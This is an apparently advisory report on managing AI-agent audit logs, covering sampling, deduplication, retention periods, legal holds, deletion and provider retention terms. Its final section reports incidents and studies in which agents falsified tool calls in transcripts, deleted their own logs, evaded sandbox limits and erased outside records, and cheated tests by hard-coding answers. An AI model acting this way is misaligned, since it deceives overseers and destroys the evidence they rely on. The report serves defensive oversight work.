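MLflow's *Sampling Strategies for Distributed Systems Observability* advises against sampling calls to language models and agents, and against sampling where volume is low or retention rules require full capture. OpenTelemetry suggests considering sampling at 1,000 or more traces a second and avoiding it at a few tens of small traces a second. The firm's agents take only about 12 actions a second, but their traces aren't small, at 120 kB each. MLflow's advice makes sense for inputs and tool calls, but the firm seems to have little reason to keep every debug line from a successful lookup.

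### Ways to shrink records instead of dropping them

| Method | What it preserves | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Deduplication: store repeated content once and refer to it | All content, while both the reference and the stored copy survive | Nothing at first, but losing one copy damages every record that refers to it |
| Lossless compression | All content | Nothing, though searching takes more work |
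| Summary | Answers to the questions its designer anticipated | Individual events and details |
| Hash with the content discarded | The ability to check a copy from elsewhere | The content itself |

**Deduplication** suits agents well because each snapshot of an agent's context repeats the one before it. If each of a task's ten steps adds 10 kB to the context, ten full snapshots take up 10 + 20 + … + 100 = 550 kB. The additions alone take up 100 kB, and a reader can rebuild every snapshot from them. This stops working when the harness compacts the context, because the new version is not just the old one plus an addition. The harness therefore has to store the result of each compaction in full. Otherwise, in the case of the lost restriction, an investigator would rebuild a context that still contained the restriction and wrongly conclude that the agent had ignored it.

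Compression lowers the storage bill, but CloudWatch charges for ingesting records based on their uncompressed size. A firm that compresses records itself and writes them directly to S3 avoids that charge but loses CloudWatch's search and alerts.

Summaries are most useful alongside the original records. An older version of a US Defense Department requirement, reproduced in Stigaview's *SRG-OS-000353-GPOS-00141*, prohibits an operating system's audit reduction function from altering the content or time order of the original records, because altered records can't be used for forensic analysis. *LEDGER* (2026) applies a similar principle to AI agents. Its software arranges a session's records into a graph that links each of the agent's claims to its evidence, and reviewers can still open the originals. This saves reviewers time but doesn't reduce storage.

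**Hashes** are the smallest option. A 32-byte hash for each of the firm's million daily snapshots adds up to about 12 GB a year, compared with 36.5 TB for the snapshots themselves. If a customer later produces the email that supposedly misled the agent, the firm can hash that copy and check whether the two hashes match. If nobody has a copy, the hash can't restore the email. The harness should hash each message and document separately, because a single hash of the whole snapshot can't be checked once any part of the snapshot is missing. Hashing also doesn't reliably hide personal data, because anyone who suspects that a hash represents a nine-digit account number can try all billion possibilities.

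### A reduction that suits one inquiry can ruin another

Researchers have studied these trade-offs longer in operating-system logs, which record events such as a program reading a file or opening a network connection. Investigators link the events into a graph and trace it backwards from the damage to find how an intruder got in, and forwards to find what else the intruder affected.

Michael, Mink and colleagues (2020), in *On the Forensic Validity of Approximated Audit Logs*, tested five ways of shrinking such logs. They staged six attacks and measured how much evidence survived by three standards:

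- *lossless*: the share of all events that remain;
- *causality-preserving*: the share that remain of the events showing a new flow of information, so that a second read of an unchanged file doesn't count;
- *attack-preserving*: the same share, but counting only events that are unique to the attack.

No method did well by the lossless standard, since every deleted event counts against it. The results for the other two, along with the reduction in size on a separate and larger dataset, were:

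| Method | What it removes | Reduction in size | Information flows kept | Attack-specific events kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causality-preserving reduction | Repeated reads and writes that show no new flow | 23% | 100% | 100% |
| Garbage collection | Events about files and other objects that no longer exist | 38% | At least 91% | 96–99% |
| LogApprox | Routine file activity that matches a learned pattern | 65% | 36% in the worst case | 100% |
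| Full dependence-preserving reduction | Events not needed for tracing connections in either direction | 85% | 6–17% in the two worst cases | 7–17% in the two worst cases |
| Source dependence-preserving reduction | Events not needed for tracing backwards | 91% | 6–17% in the two worst cases | 7–17% in the two worst cases |

LogApprox kept everything that distinguished the attack from normal activity, but in one case it lost nearly two-thirds of the information flows. An investigator could use its log to see how the intruder's actions differed from those of ordinary programs, but might struggle to determine exactly which files' contents could have reached the intruder. Garbage collection may delete the events that show an intruder sending data out, because network connections are short-lived.

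The two dependence-preserving methods can still be useful despite their low scores. Another team identified an attack in a log processed with the full version. Michael and colleagues suggest that when storage is limited, a sparse log covering a long period may be better than a dense log covering a short one, because analysts can still find the root cause of an old attack.

The study is limited because LogApprox is the researchers' own method, six attacks are a small sample, and the researchers counted surviving events without testing whether an investigator would reach the right answer. A follow-up paper, *FAuST* (Inam, Goyal and colleagues, 2022), identified groups of reduction methods that work well together.

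LogApprox's approach would be risky for AI agents because the attack-preserving standard depends on an attacker's actions differing from normal ones. An agent manipulated into issuing a refund uses the same tool in the same way as it does for a legitimate refund, so a filter that removed routine refund activity could remove the only evidence of the manipulation.

### Shortening agent traces

Research on agents has so far concentrated on making them cheaper to run. *Reducing Cost of LLM Agents with Trajectory Reduction* (2025) presents AgentDiet, which uses a language model to shorten a coding agent's history of steps. It removes useless or redundant content, such as most of a huge file when the agent needed only one part. According to the paper, fixed rules can't do this well because every software project formats its output differently.

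AgentDiet is a sensible way to cut running costs, but using it to shorten an audit log is dangerous. Its model might well remove a hidden instruction from a file as useless, because the instruction has nothing to do with the task. The firm can still let AgentDiet shorten what the agent reads, provided the firm applies its own rules to the original text and also logs the shortened version, since the agent's later decisions depend on it.

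*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, matches the level of detail in a trace to its use. Records of whole runs are enough for a coarse audit, and records of steps help with debugging. Enforcing safety rules requires records of tool calls and their parameters, and checking facts requires a link from each claim to its source. Tracing individual words or passages gives the most detail and has the highest overhead.

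*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a middle course, in which the harness writes a record whenever information moves, for example into memory or to another agent. For a tool call, the record includes the arguments, the approval and the source of the inputs. Hashes and labels let a reader trace text from a web page into memory and then into a later action, even if the operator has discarded the text. The investigator could then see the route the hidden instruction took, but would need a surviving copy of the page to read the instruction itself.

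*When is logging sufficient* (2025) finds that most research in the area is about filtering existing logs and that there is little specific guidance on what to log in the first place. Operators therefore have to judge for themselves what each record is worth.

### Comparing a record's value with its cost

For disposable records, the operator can compare expected value with cost and keep a record if

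*q* × *s* × *v* > *c* + *h*

where

- *q* is the probability that someone investigates the action while the record still exists;
- *s* is the probability that the record then settles something the other records can't;
- *v* is the value of settling it;
- *c* is the cost of sending and storing the record;
- *h* is the expected harm from holding it, mainly to privacy.

Sending one day's million context snapshots to CloudWatch and storing them for a year costs $57. Suppose the firm investigates ten of that day's actions, the snapshot settles the question in a fifth of those cases, and each answer is worth $50. The snapshots are then worth 10 × 0.2 × $50 = $100, so the firm should keep them if it ignores privacy. If it investigates only five actions, the snapshots are worth $50 and it should drop them.

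The privacy risk of keeping snapshots can cost more than storing them. If there is a 1% chance each year that someone steals the snapshots, and a theft would cost $5 million, the expected harm is $50,000 a year, or $137 a day. This raises the total cost to $194 a day, so the firm should drop the snapshots even with ten investigations.

Keeping a random tenth of the traces would not change this result. For one-off incidents, the sample provides about a tenth of the value at a tenth of the storage cost. Random sampling is worthwhile for recurring problems, because the first few thousand traces reveal most of what there is to learn. A sample of 10,000 traces is enough to measure the rate of a failure that affects 1% of tasks to within about 0.2 percentage points.

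Choosing records by their likely value works better for incidents. Suppose 1% of the firm's actions are refunds above $500, and explaining a wrong refund is worth $1,000. If the firm investigates these refunds at the same rate as other actions, their snapshots are worth $20 a day and cost about $2, including the privacy risk, so the firm should keep all of them.

Only *c* is close to a known quantity, because the firm can measure its records and read its bill. It can estimate *q* from past investigations, but these include only the incidents that somebody noticed. It can test *s* by checking whether staff would have reached the same answer in old cases without the snapshot. The values of *v* and *h* are mostly guesses, and a rare, very expensive incident could dominate both. The firm should try high and low values for each guess. If the decision changes, the firm could keep everything for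 a trial month and count how often investigators use each type of record.

Help Net Security's *Companies are discarding the logs they need to catch a breach* observes that the teams managing log retention usually have spending targets, while the security teams that need the logs have separate goals. A team with a spending target can calculate the savings to the dollar and may treat an uncertain benefit as zero. The staff who investigate incidents should therefore estimate *q*, *s* and *v*, and the firm should record those estimates with the rule for dropping records.

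Based on the guesses above, the firm might keep full traces for large refunds, refusals and failures, which make up perhaps 5% of its actions, and for a random 1% of the rest. It would also keep the mandatory records and a set of hashes for every action. This would cost about $1,900 a year instead of $25,000. OpenTelemetry cautions that sampling also has costs, including the engineering work to maintain it. The $23,000 saved might pay for only a month or two of an engineer's time, so for a firm this size, privacy is a better reason than storage costs to drop the other snapshots.

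## How long to keep records and when to delete them

Every record needs a retention period, and the right length depends on what the record is for. Developers need a debug line until they have fixed the fault, while the firm needs the record of an authorization decision until a dispute over the refund is unlikely. AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP03 Implement structured logging and comprehensive audit trails* sorts agents' logs by purpose and suggests keeping debug logs for 7–14 days, operational logs used to investigate incidents for 30–90 days, and compliance logs used in audits and legal disputes for one to seven years. Each kind goes into its own stream, so the firm doesn't pay to store debug logs for as long as compliance logs.

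These ranges are a starting point, but incidents can take longer than 90 days to come to light.

### The detection delay

A record helps an investigator only if the need for it arises before the record expires. The detection delay, *D*, is the time between an action and the moment someone realizes that its records matter. If the firm keeps records for *T* days, the share of incidents whose records still exist when needed is the probability that the delay is at most *T*:

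coverage = P(*D* ≤ *T*)

The simplest model is an exponential distribution, in which an undiscovered incident is equally likely to surface on any given day, however old it is. If the average delay is *m* days,

P(*D* ≤ *T*) = 1 − e^(−*T*/*m*)

If incidents take an average of 60 days to surface, keeping records for 30 days covers 1 − e^(−0.5), or 39%, of them, and keeping records for six months covers 95%. Coverage also depends on how the delays are distributed. The last column below has the same 60-day average, but 90% of its incidents surface after an average of 20 days and the other 10% after an average of 420.

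| Retention period | Coverage if all delays average 60 days | Coverage with a slow 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 39% | 71% |
| 90 days | 78% | 91% |
| Six months | 95% | 93% |
| One year | 99.8% | 96% |
| Three years | Nearly 100% | 99% |

In the second case, six months of retention looks almost as good as in the first, but it misses about two-thirds of the slow incidents. Some incidents are slow to surface because somebody has hidden them, so the missed ones may include the worst.

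The firm can estimate delays from its past investigations, but its own deletions will make the estimate too low. Suppose the true average delay is 60 days and the firm deletes all records after 90. If it can investigate only incidents that surface before then, the average delay in its case files will be about 34 days. If the firm used 34 days in the formula, it would conclude that 90 days of retention covers 93% of incidents, when it covers 78%. The firm should therefore also count complaints and alerts that arrived too late to investigate.

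For disposable records, the firm can go further and calculate when to stop keeping them. If one day's records would be worth *V* in total when kept forever, and holding them costs *k* a day, another day of storage stops being worthwhile at

*T* = *m* × ln(*V* ÷ (*m* × *k*))

For one day's context snapshots of refunds above $500, the earlier guesses were $20 for *V* and about 0.4 cents for *k*, nearly all of it for the privacy risk. If the average detection delay is 60 days, the firm should delete these snapshots after about 265 days. If the average is 180 days, it should keep them for about 600. The retention period depends much more on the detection delay than on the price of storage.

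### The Medicare portal timeline

The break-in at Services Australia's Medicare statistics portal is a useful test case because documents tabled in parliament give most of the dates. The table follows Information Age's reconstruction and uses Australian Eastern Standard Time.

| Date in 2026 | Days since access | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | 0 | The agent gains access between about 4 and 5 a.m. |
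| 12 August | 54 | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident by this date |
| 10 September | 83 | OpenAI emails Services Australia |
| 11 September | 84 | The agency's cybersecurity team finds the email in a daily check of the inbox |
| 15 September | 88 | The team confirms the vulnerability, and the agency takes the portal offline |
| 18 September | 91 | The team is still reviewing logs |

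The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) and reports from other outlets date the access to 18 June, which makes the delay 84 days rather than 83. The extra day comes from the time difference. Both the break-in and the email fell a day earlier in California than in Australia, so the delay is 83 days in either place.

The retention periods of the logs involved are unknown, so this example is hypothetical. If Services Australia had kept its server logs for 60 days, they would have expired on 18 August. A warning on 12 August would have arrived six days before the logs expired, but the actual email came 23 days after that date. With 90 days of retention, the agency would have had six days after finding the email to suspend deletion. Such a long delay isn't unusual in the exponential model with a 60-day average, where a quarter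 of incidents take at least 83 days to surface.

The agency's own monitoring missed the break-in, so its discovery depended on OpenAI's records. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's investigation will examine why the monitoring missed it. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI began reviewing old training and evaluation runs and found the incident there. Infosecurity Magazine reports that OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face break-in on 20 July. If OpenAI had deleted its transcripts after 30 days, the one showing the Medicare access would have been deleted on 19 July, one day earlier.

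OpenAI's account also changed after the first notification. In its email of 10 September, OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. On 28 September it published *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). The version relayed in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. An agency that had closed the case after reading the email and let its logs expire could not have checked the second account.

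Outsiders can't check either account without the records. Martin (2026) reported in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* that archived code from the website directed visitors to an entry point that needed no login, so the agent may not have had to bypass any access controls. OpenAI's later statement that the model ran commands and wrote files suggests it did more than follow a link. The agent's activity log would probably settle the question, but neither side had released it when Martin wrote.

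On 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer told an Australian parliamentary hearing that the company was reviewing tests going back to November 2025, more than ten months earlier. If OpenAI had kept records for only six months, it could not have reviewed anything from before April. The Standard's *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity* reports that the material amounts to roughly 50 petabytes, and The News International's *OpenAI reveals new detail on Australia Medicare hack probe* reports that reviewing it costs more than $500,000 a day. Storing 50 petabytes at Amazon's cheapest archive price would cost about $50,000 a month, though OpenAI may pay a quite different amount. An operator that budgets only for storage could therefore be unable to afford to search its records.

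### Storage tiers and overwriting

Operators reduce the cost of long retention by moving records to cheaper storage tiers as they age. The fastest tier lets staff search records within seconds and costs the most. Archive tiers are far cheaper, but retrieving a record can take hours, and staff may have to load it into another system before they can search it. An auditor can wait a day for an old authorization record, but a security team dealing with a live break-in often can't. The firm could therefore keep mandatory records in a searchable tier for 90 days, which covers 78% of incidents in the 60-day model, and then archive them.

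Archiving a record doesn't delete it from faster storage unless the operator arranges that. Every copy, including backups, needs its own deletion date. Otherwise the firm may tell a customer that it has deleted a conversation that is still in a backup.

AWS recommends storing compliance logs with Object Lock in compliance mode. Nobody, including the account's owner, can delete a locked record or shorten its retention period before that period ends. This protects records of authorization decisions well, but if the harness writes a customer's medical details to a record locked for seven years, the firm can't remove them until the lock expires. A partial remedy is to encrypt each customer's records with a separate key and destroy the key when the records should be deleted.

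Some stores have no deletion date at all, because they have a fixed size and overwrite the oldest records when they fill up. Their retention period is simply

*T* = capacity ÷ rate at which records arrive

The firm's 60 GB disk normally holds 30 days of mandatory records. During the refund rush, when agents work about 11.5 times as fast as usual, it would hold just over two and a half days of them if it overwrote old ones. A fixed-size store therefore covers the shortest period when the system is busiest. A firm that promises to keep records for a minimum period has to size the store for its busiest month or copy records elsewhere before the store overwrites them.

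Evidence on the computer an employee was using can disappear even faster. Wityak told Help Net Security that if the evidence of an incident exists only in that computer's memory, anything the employee does next may permanently overwrite it, so she asks clients to secure the computer first.

### Locking records after an event

A store that overwrites old records can still preserve the important ones if an event triggers a lock. Event data recorders in cars work this way. The US regulation 49 CFR Part 563 sets rules for recorders that manufacturers choose to install in light vehicles. The recorder continually replaces its last few seconds of data, such as speed and braking. If the vehicle's speed changes by at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds, the recorder saves a record of the event.

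Whether the recorder keeps a record depends on how serious the event was. If a frontal airbag deploys, the recorder must lock the record so that no later event can overwrite it. When the memory is full, the recorder may replace the record of a lesser bump with the next event. The rule originally required five seconds of data from before a crash. In December 2024 the US road safety regulator decided to extend this to 20 seconds for future vehicles, because the causes of a crash often begin more than five seconds before it.

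The firm could similarly keep all its context snapshots for 30 days and lock a trace's snapshots for a year if a customer complains, a bank reverses the payment or a security tool raises an alert. If this happens to 1% of actions, the locked snapshots add 365 GB to the 3 TB in the 30-day window. The lock should also cover linked traces, such as an earlier session in which the agent saved a harmful instruction to its memory.

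A crash triggers the recorder within a fraction of a second, though, while a complaint about a refund may take months to arrive. If delays average 60 days, only 39% of the triggers will arrive within the 30-day window. Locking makes a given window more useful, but the firm still has to base the window's length on how long it takes to detect problems.

**Legal holds** work on the same principle, but people start them. In US federal courts, a party must preserve relevant records once it reasonably expects litigation, which can be well before anyone files a lawsuit. If it loses electronic records that nobody can replace because it didn't take reasonable steps to preserve them, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets the court order remedies for the harm to the other side. If the party meant to deprive the other side of the evidence, the judge may tell the jury to presume the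 records were unfavorable to that party.

To place a hold, the firm first identifies the traces, accounts and dates that may matter. It then suspends scheduled deletion in every storage tier, copies the relevant records out of any store that overwrites itself, and asks outside suppliers to preserve theirs. When the dispute ends, someone has to lift the hold, or the records will never be deleted. A hold on a few thousand traces is manageable if the firm can find them by identifier, but without identifiers its lawyers may have to put every record on hold.

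A company may not have access to some relevant records. Arnold & Porter's *Your eDiscovery Playbook Should Account For Employees’ AI Agents* (2026) considers employees who connect personal AI agents to their work accounts. If such an agent sends a business email, the company has the email, but the agent's instructions, drafts, memory and record of approvals are in the employee's account with the AI provider. The company's duty to produce them depends on whether a court finds that it controls them, and its policies on personal devices may affect that finding.

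### Reasons to delete records

Article 5 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets the firm keep only the personal data its purpose requires (data minimisation), and lets it keep that data in a form that identifies people only for as long as the purpose requires (storage limitation). The regulation sets no number of days, so the firm has to choose a period and justify it. The firm can reasonably base the period on an estimate of detection delay, but not on the chance that a record might be useful someday. People can also ask the firm to erase their data, but exceptions include data the firm has a legal duty to keep or needs for legal claims.

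Wityak, writing about security measures, says a company is in a better position with a regulator if it wrote down why it made a decision and when it would review that decision. The same advice applies to retention, so the firm should record the purpose and the estimate behind each retention period.

Old records also make a data breach worse. In March 2023, thieves stole 7.9 million driver's license numbers from Latitude Financial Services, an Australian lender. Latitude said at the time that it had collected about 3.2 million of them in the previous ten years. A ten-year limit on retention would have kept the other roughly 4.7 million from the thieves.

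Users' expectations are a separate reason to delete records. Someone who presses "delete" expects the conversation to disappear, and may have written more freely because of that. Deletion matters more with agents because their logs combine information that used to sit in different accounts. Arnold & Porter describe a morning briefing that ranks a client deadline next to a child's medical appointment. If the deadline becomes relevant to a lawsuit, the records gathered for the case will also include the appointment unless somebody removes it by hand.

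AWS recommends removing personal information before a log reaches storage, because otherwise everyone who later reads the log becomes a data protection concern. This is good advice for free text in debug lines, but in mandatory records it can destroy evidence, such as the account number on a refund. The firm should keep those fields and restrict who can read them.

The main reason to keep records is that a firm can always delete them later but can't recover them once they're gone. People may also be more likely to delete evidence of something improper than an ordinary conversation, so the records that remain can mislead. Both arguments came up in a dispute over ChatGPT's logs.

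### The order to preserve ChatGPT's logs

The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023, alleging in part that ChatGPT could reproduce its articles. The Times and other publishers wanted ChatGPT's output logs as evidence. OpenAI was still deleting conversations when users asked it to, and the publishers suspected that people who used ChatGPT to get around paywalls were especially likely to delete theirs.

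On 13 May 2025, a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve and separate all output log data that it would otherwise have deleted, even when a user had requested deletion or a privacy law required it. OpenAI objected that this broke its promises to people who had nothing to do with the case, but the district judge upheld the order in June. According to OpenAI, the order did not affect business customers with ChatGPT Enterprise or developers with zero-retention contracts, whose content it was not storing.

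The publishers were right that user deletions can bias the measured rate of reproduction. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 conversations reproduce an article, and users delete half of those but only a tenth of the rest. The surviving logs contain 5 such conversations out of 896, so the measured rate is 0.56% when the true rate is 1%. But a random sample of the deleted conversations would be enough to correct this bias, for the same reason that 10,000 traces are enough to measure a common failure. Keeping a sample would also have exposed far fewer people than keeping every deleted conversation.

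In October 2025, the judge approved an agreement that ended OpenAI's general duty to preserve new data as of 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already preserved and continue preserving logs linked to accounts the publishers had flagged. In November, the judge ordered OpenAI to give the publishers a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed.

For about four and a half months, a court order prevented OpenAI from deleting conversations as it had promised. A firm can't rule out a similar order, so it shouldn't promise customers unconditional deletion. A broad order is less likely if the firm can preserve a sample, or the records of particular accounts, on short notice, because it can then offer the judge a narrower option than stopping deletion for everyone.

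### What AI providers keep

Most firms get their language model from a provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic, which also keeps some records. Retention periods vary by provider and by product.

| Service | What the provider keeps | Default period |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API, most functions | Abuse monitoring logs, which may include prompts and responses | Up to 30 days |
| OpenAI Responses API | Stored responses | At least 30 days |
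| OpenAI Conversations API | Conversations | Until the customer deletes them |
| Anthropic API | Inputs and outputs | Up to 30 days |
| Claude Enterprise | Chats and other content | Indefinitely, unless the customer sets a period |
| Claude Code and Cowork, sessions on users' machines | Transcripts that organizations can retrieve through Anthropic's Compliance API | Six years, unless the customer sets a period |

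The OpenAI entries come from OpenAI's developer documentation as of November 2026. The Anthropic entries come from Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?*, *API and data retention* and instructions for setting a custom period. Consumers have different terms. Anthropic removes a chat from its back-end systems within 30 days after a consumer deletes it, but may keep a de-identified copy for up to five years if the consumer allows training on the data.

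Both companies offer zero-retention contracts, but both make exceptions. Once OpenAI approves a customer for zero retention, it leaves the customer's content out of its abuse monitoring logs and ignores any request to store a response. Anthropic does not store a zero-retention customer's prompts or responses once the API has answered. However, OpenAI can withdraw a model from zero retention for a particular customer, after written notice, and then keep and review content that its classifiers flag. It also keeps images that may show child sexual abuse, regardless of the contract. Anthropic requires zero-retention customers to turn retention on before they can use certain designated models, so a firm's retention terms can change when it switches to a newer model.

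Anthropic's and OpenAI's current terms allow them to keep flagged content for longer than the default, Anthropic to enforce its usage policy and OpenAI to protect its services and other people from harm. A July 2024 version of Anthropic's *How long do you store personal data* gave periods of up to two years for flagged prompts and outputs from consumer and test services, and seven years for the scores its safety classifiers assigned. Anthropic has since changed other retention periods, so these may be out of date.

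The firm can't treat the provider's records as a backup of its audit log. Providers keep abuse logs to detect misuse of their models, and a classifier built for that probably wouldn't flag a refund to the wrong customer. Even if the provider agreed to hand over a 30-day copy, it would cover only 39% of incidents in the 60-day model and fall short of the AI Act's six-month minimum. Under a zero-retention contract, the firm has the only copy of the model's input and output.

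A firm that needs to explain individual decisions must therefore save the following itself:

- the request as the harness sent it and the response as it arrived, with the exact model version, the time and the provider's request identifier;
- the agent's identity and the permissions, tools and access credentials' scope in force at that moment, which Infosecurity Magazine recommends recording because they may differ from those granted at deployment;
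- files the agent created in a container hosted by OpenAI, which deletes them when the container expires;
- data exchanged with outside tool servers, which have retention policies of their own.

The firm also has to control who can change its retention settings. When an administrator shortens the retention period in Claude Enterprise, Anthropic immediately schedules everything older than the new limit for permanent deletion. Deletion can take several days, but Anthropic warns customers not to rely on that delay to reverse the change. During a legal hold, the firm should first export the relevant records and require a second person to approve any change to the period.

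## Evidence that AI agents alter or delete their own records

Having a second person approve every deletion protects the firm's records from its own administrators. It offers no protection if the agent itself can change or delete records, which is possible when the harness writes the log on the machine where the agent works. How seriously the firm should take this depends on the agent's:

- capability: whether it is able to falsify, change or delete its records;
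- tendency: how often it does so under particular instructions and rewards;
- intent: whether it does so to mislead someone.

Evidence that an agent can alter its records, that it has done so, or that it meant to hide something is weak evidence of the other two. An agent that clears out old files to free up disk space may delete its log without meaning to hide anything, and an agent that left its log alone in a hundred tests may still be able to rewrite it.

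### The Hugging Face transcripts

The most detailed evidence from a real incident is in METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark that requires an agent to break into a program through one specified weakness and bring back a piece of data, called the flag, as proof. Its creators estimate that 30–40% of the tasks are impossible. The agents had worked out how to produce flags without breaking in, but they believed the automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained improperly, so they had a reason to change what the transcripts showed. OpenAI had not in fact set up that check.

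METR found that at least 20% of the agents in its dataset expressed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. METR expects the true share to be higher because the classifier that counted these agents seems to have applied a narrow standard. Some earlier estimates, which used looser criteria and included some other ways of tampering with the scorer, were about 50%.

The 20% figure mostly describes agents that had already joined a group looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI found most of the dataset's roughly 1,300 transcripts by searching for agents that had used an unsanctioned message board, where agents shared these methods. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in all. Twenty percent of 1,300 is 260 agents, so if OpenAI launched 20,000 and none of the others had any interest in tampering, the overall share would be 1.3%. The 1,300 agents also did not all decide independently.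 One agent handed out hundreds of assignments on the board, and more than 15% of these were about manipulating transcripts.

Some agents partly succeeded, finding a way to make a transcript show one tool call while they ran a different one. At least 96 transcripts contain clear evidence of this, and METR knows that its search missed some cases. All the falsifications it found were small tests, and it saw no agent use the technique to get a passing score. A thorough falsification might leave no evidence, but METR argues that if agents had managed one, it would probably have seen some moderately serious cases too. This inference is reasonable but covers only the period up to 13 July.

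Agents had less success with entries that already existed. Several realized that they could edit or delete the logs in their own working environment, but correctly concluded that a scorer would not rely on these logs. Some deleted them anyway in case it helped. METR found no agent that had changed its real transcript after it was recorded, but could not rule it out. The Straits Times' *Rogue OpenAI agents covered up tracks after hacking government websites, report says* reports that OpenAI acknowledged in late August that its models had sometimes tried and failed to erase or modify their activity logs in internal tests.

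The falsified tool calls differ from edited logs because they were false when written. A signature added at that time would only confirm that nobody had changed them since. An investigator would need a record from an independent source to expose them. The agents did have to take some visible steps before falsifying the calls, so a careful reader could at least find the point after which a transcript was unreliable.

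The reasoning traces are unusually explicit about intent. In every case METR saw, the agent's stated aim was to fool the automated scorer, not a person. This is good evidence that those agents meant to deceive the scorer, but weaker evidence that none of them meant to deceive people, because an agent may not write down all its reasons. A false tool call misleads a human investigator regardless of whom the agent meant to deceive.

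METR could read these plans because the agents did little to disguise their reasoning, even though a scorer with the full transcript could also have read it. METR doesn't know why, but one possibility it suggests is that OpenAI tries to avoid training on reasoning traces, so the agents may have learned not to guard against scorers reading them. An operator can't count on other models to leave their reasoning undisguised.

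METR also had to delegate most of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. One analysis agent described a change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that the change was malicious and deceptive. METR found no specific case of the model lying to it, but was not confident that it would have noticed. An operator that uses a model to review logs of the same model's behavior should have people check a sample of the model's findings against the original records.

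### Missing records on outside services

Asymmetric Security, a digital forensics firm, studied a separate set of incidents, in which OpenAI agents collected data from websites between March and September 2026. Smalley (2026) reports in *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites* that the agents targeted 55 sites, including those of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Mayo Clinic, and that most of the data was public.

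*Rogue Agents Investigation* (Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues, 2026) is Asymmetric's own account of its 48-hour investigation, which used only publicly available data. The agents seem to have started with ordinary research tasks, such as finding Australian health statistics, possibly as part of an evaluation. When they had trouble getting the information, they used outside services to get around the limits of their sandbox, the restricted environment in which they ran. Some of these tactics left records "erased or inaccessible", so the investigators could not rule out that the agents had reached sensitive data.

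According to The Straits Times, the agents ran their searches from private accounts with a web analytics provider, which made the searches hard to see. They also set up short-lived email inboxes, including one that would delete itself after 48 hours. Asymmetric could not determine whether the agents had covered their tracks deliberately, according to the article, although its headline describes a cover-up. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI agents hid hacking traces on government sites*, which relays a Financial Times report, offers another possible explanation, that the behavior resulted from the constraints of a test exercise. An agent that needs an email address to open an account might choose a temporary inbox simply because it is quick to set up.

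In reply, an OpenAI spokesperson told AFP that most of the activity the company had reviewed so far involved routine research tasks, such as reading public web pages, and that its models often use government websites as authoritative sources. OpenAI also told the Financial Times that it was reviewing misaligned activity and notifying organizations when it found a potential impact on their systems. Neither quoted statement explains why the records are missing.

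The agents' reasoning traces would be the best evidence of intent. Antena 3's *Au acționat ca niște hackeri umani* reports Majid's point that OpenAI has the main access to these traces, while the affected organizations have some records of their own. Asymmetric's findings show that agents' activity can leave gaps in other people's records, but not why the agents acted as they did. To judge that, an outsider would need to compare the traces with the organizations' records.

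Records on an outside service may also be missing for reasons unrelated to the agent. Majid and colleagues reproduce a message from 21 June in which an agent on one of the health research tasks asked wiki users for data and ways to retrieve it. A wiki administrator later deleted the page, and the message is still readable only because another website had preserved it.

### Coding agents that left their transcripts alone

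Controlled experiments can measure how often agents misbehave better than incidents can, because the researcher knows how many agents had the opportunity. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude models coding tasks whose visible tests no correct solution could pass. An agent could pass only by cheating, for example by hard-coding the wrong answer that a test expected for a particular input. Claude Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 39 of 180 impossible tasks, Opus 5.5 on 5 of 180 and Haiku 5.5 on 2 of 120.

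In a later pilot of 40 runs, Sonnet could edit a transcript that a judge would read, and it never did. This is evidence that agents don't routinely tamper with their records when they can, but zero cases in 40 runs is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 9%. If the firm's refund tasks take five actions each, its agents handle 200,000 tasks a day. Tampering in one task in a thousand would then mean 200 falsified logs a day. At that rate, a 40-run test would find no tampering 96% of the time.

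Ghosh also scripted the tampering to test its effect on a review. A single rewrite of the agent's copy of the transcript hid two tool calls from the judge, but both remained in the signed record, which the host machine kept outside the agent's sandbox. The judge was a simple keyword program. A person or a language model might have noticed something odd, but could not have assessed the missing calls without another record of them.

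Ghosh also reports results that bear on the agents' intent. When asked for a final report, the agents admitted in all 55 cheats in the main study that the code contained a special case. Without that request, Sonnet and Opus mentioned the special case in none of 52 cheats, mostly because they wrote no visible text. In an earlier pilot with a small model, nine runs were labelled false claims of success based only on the agent's actions, but in all nine the agent had openly reported changing the test. An auditor who has only a record of actions may therefore mistake disclosed behavior for deception, and should check what the agent told its user before drawing a conclusion.

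Warning Sonnet about monitoring also greatly reduced cheating. On 60 of the impossible tasks, it cheated 22 times by default and 8 times when its instructions added that an AI reviewer would read the full transcript. Adding "This session is recorded." cut the number to 6. In the Hugging Face incident, however, agents researched how to falsify the transcript because they believed a scorer would read it. The two cases differ in models, tasks and length, and Ghosh's agents could not alter the official record when they received these warnings. Nobody has tested which difference matters, so the firm could reasonably warn its agents about monitoring but shouldn't rely on the warning to protect the log.

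### What the evidence supports

| Evidence | Capability | Tendency | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's Hugging Face transcripts | Agents falsified new entries; no successful change to old ones found | At least 20% interested and over 7% falsified something, among agents selected mostly for using the message board | To fool an automated scorer, by the agents' own account |
| Asymmetric's investigation | Agents' activity left some outside records erased or inaccessible | No rate, because the total number of runs is unknown | Not established |
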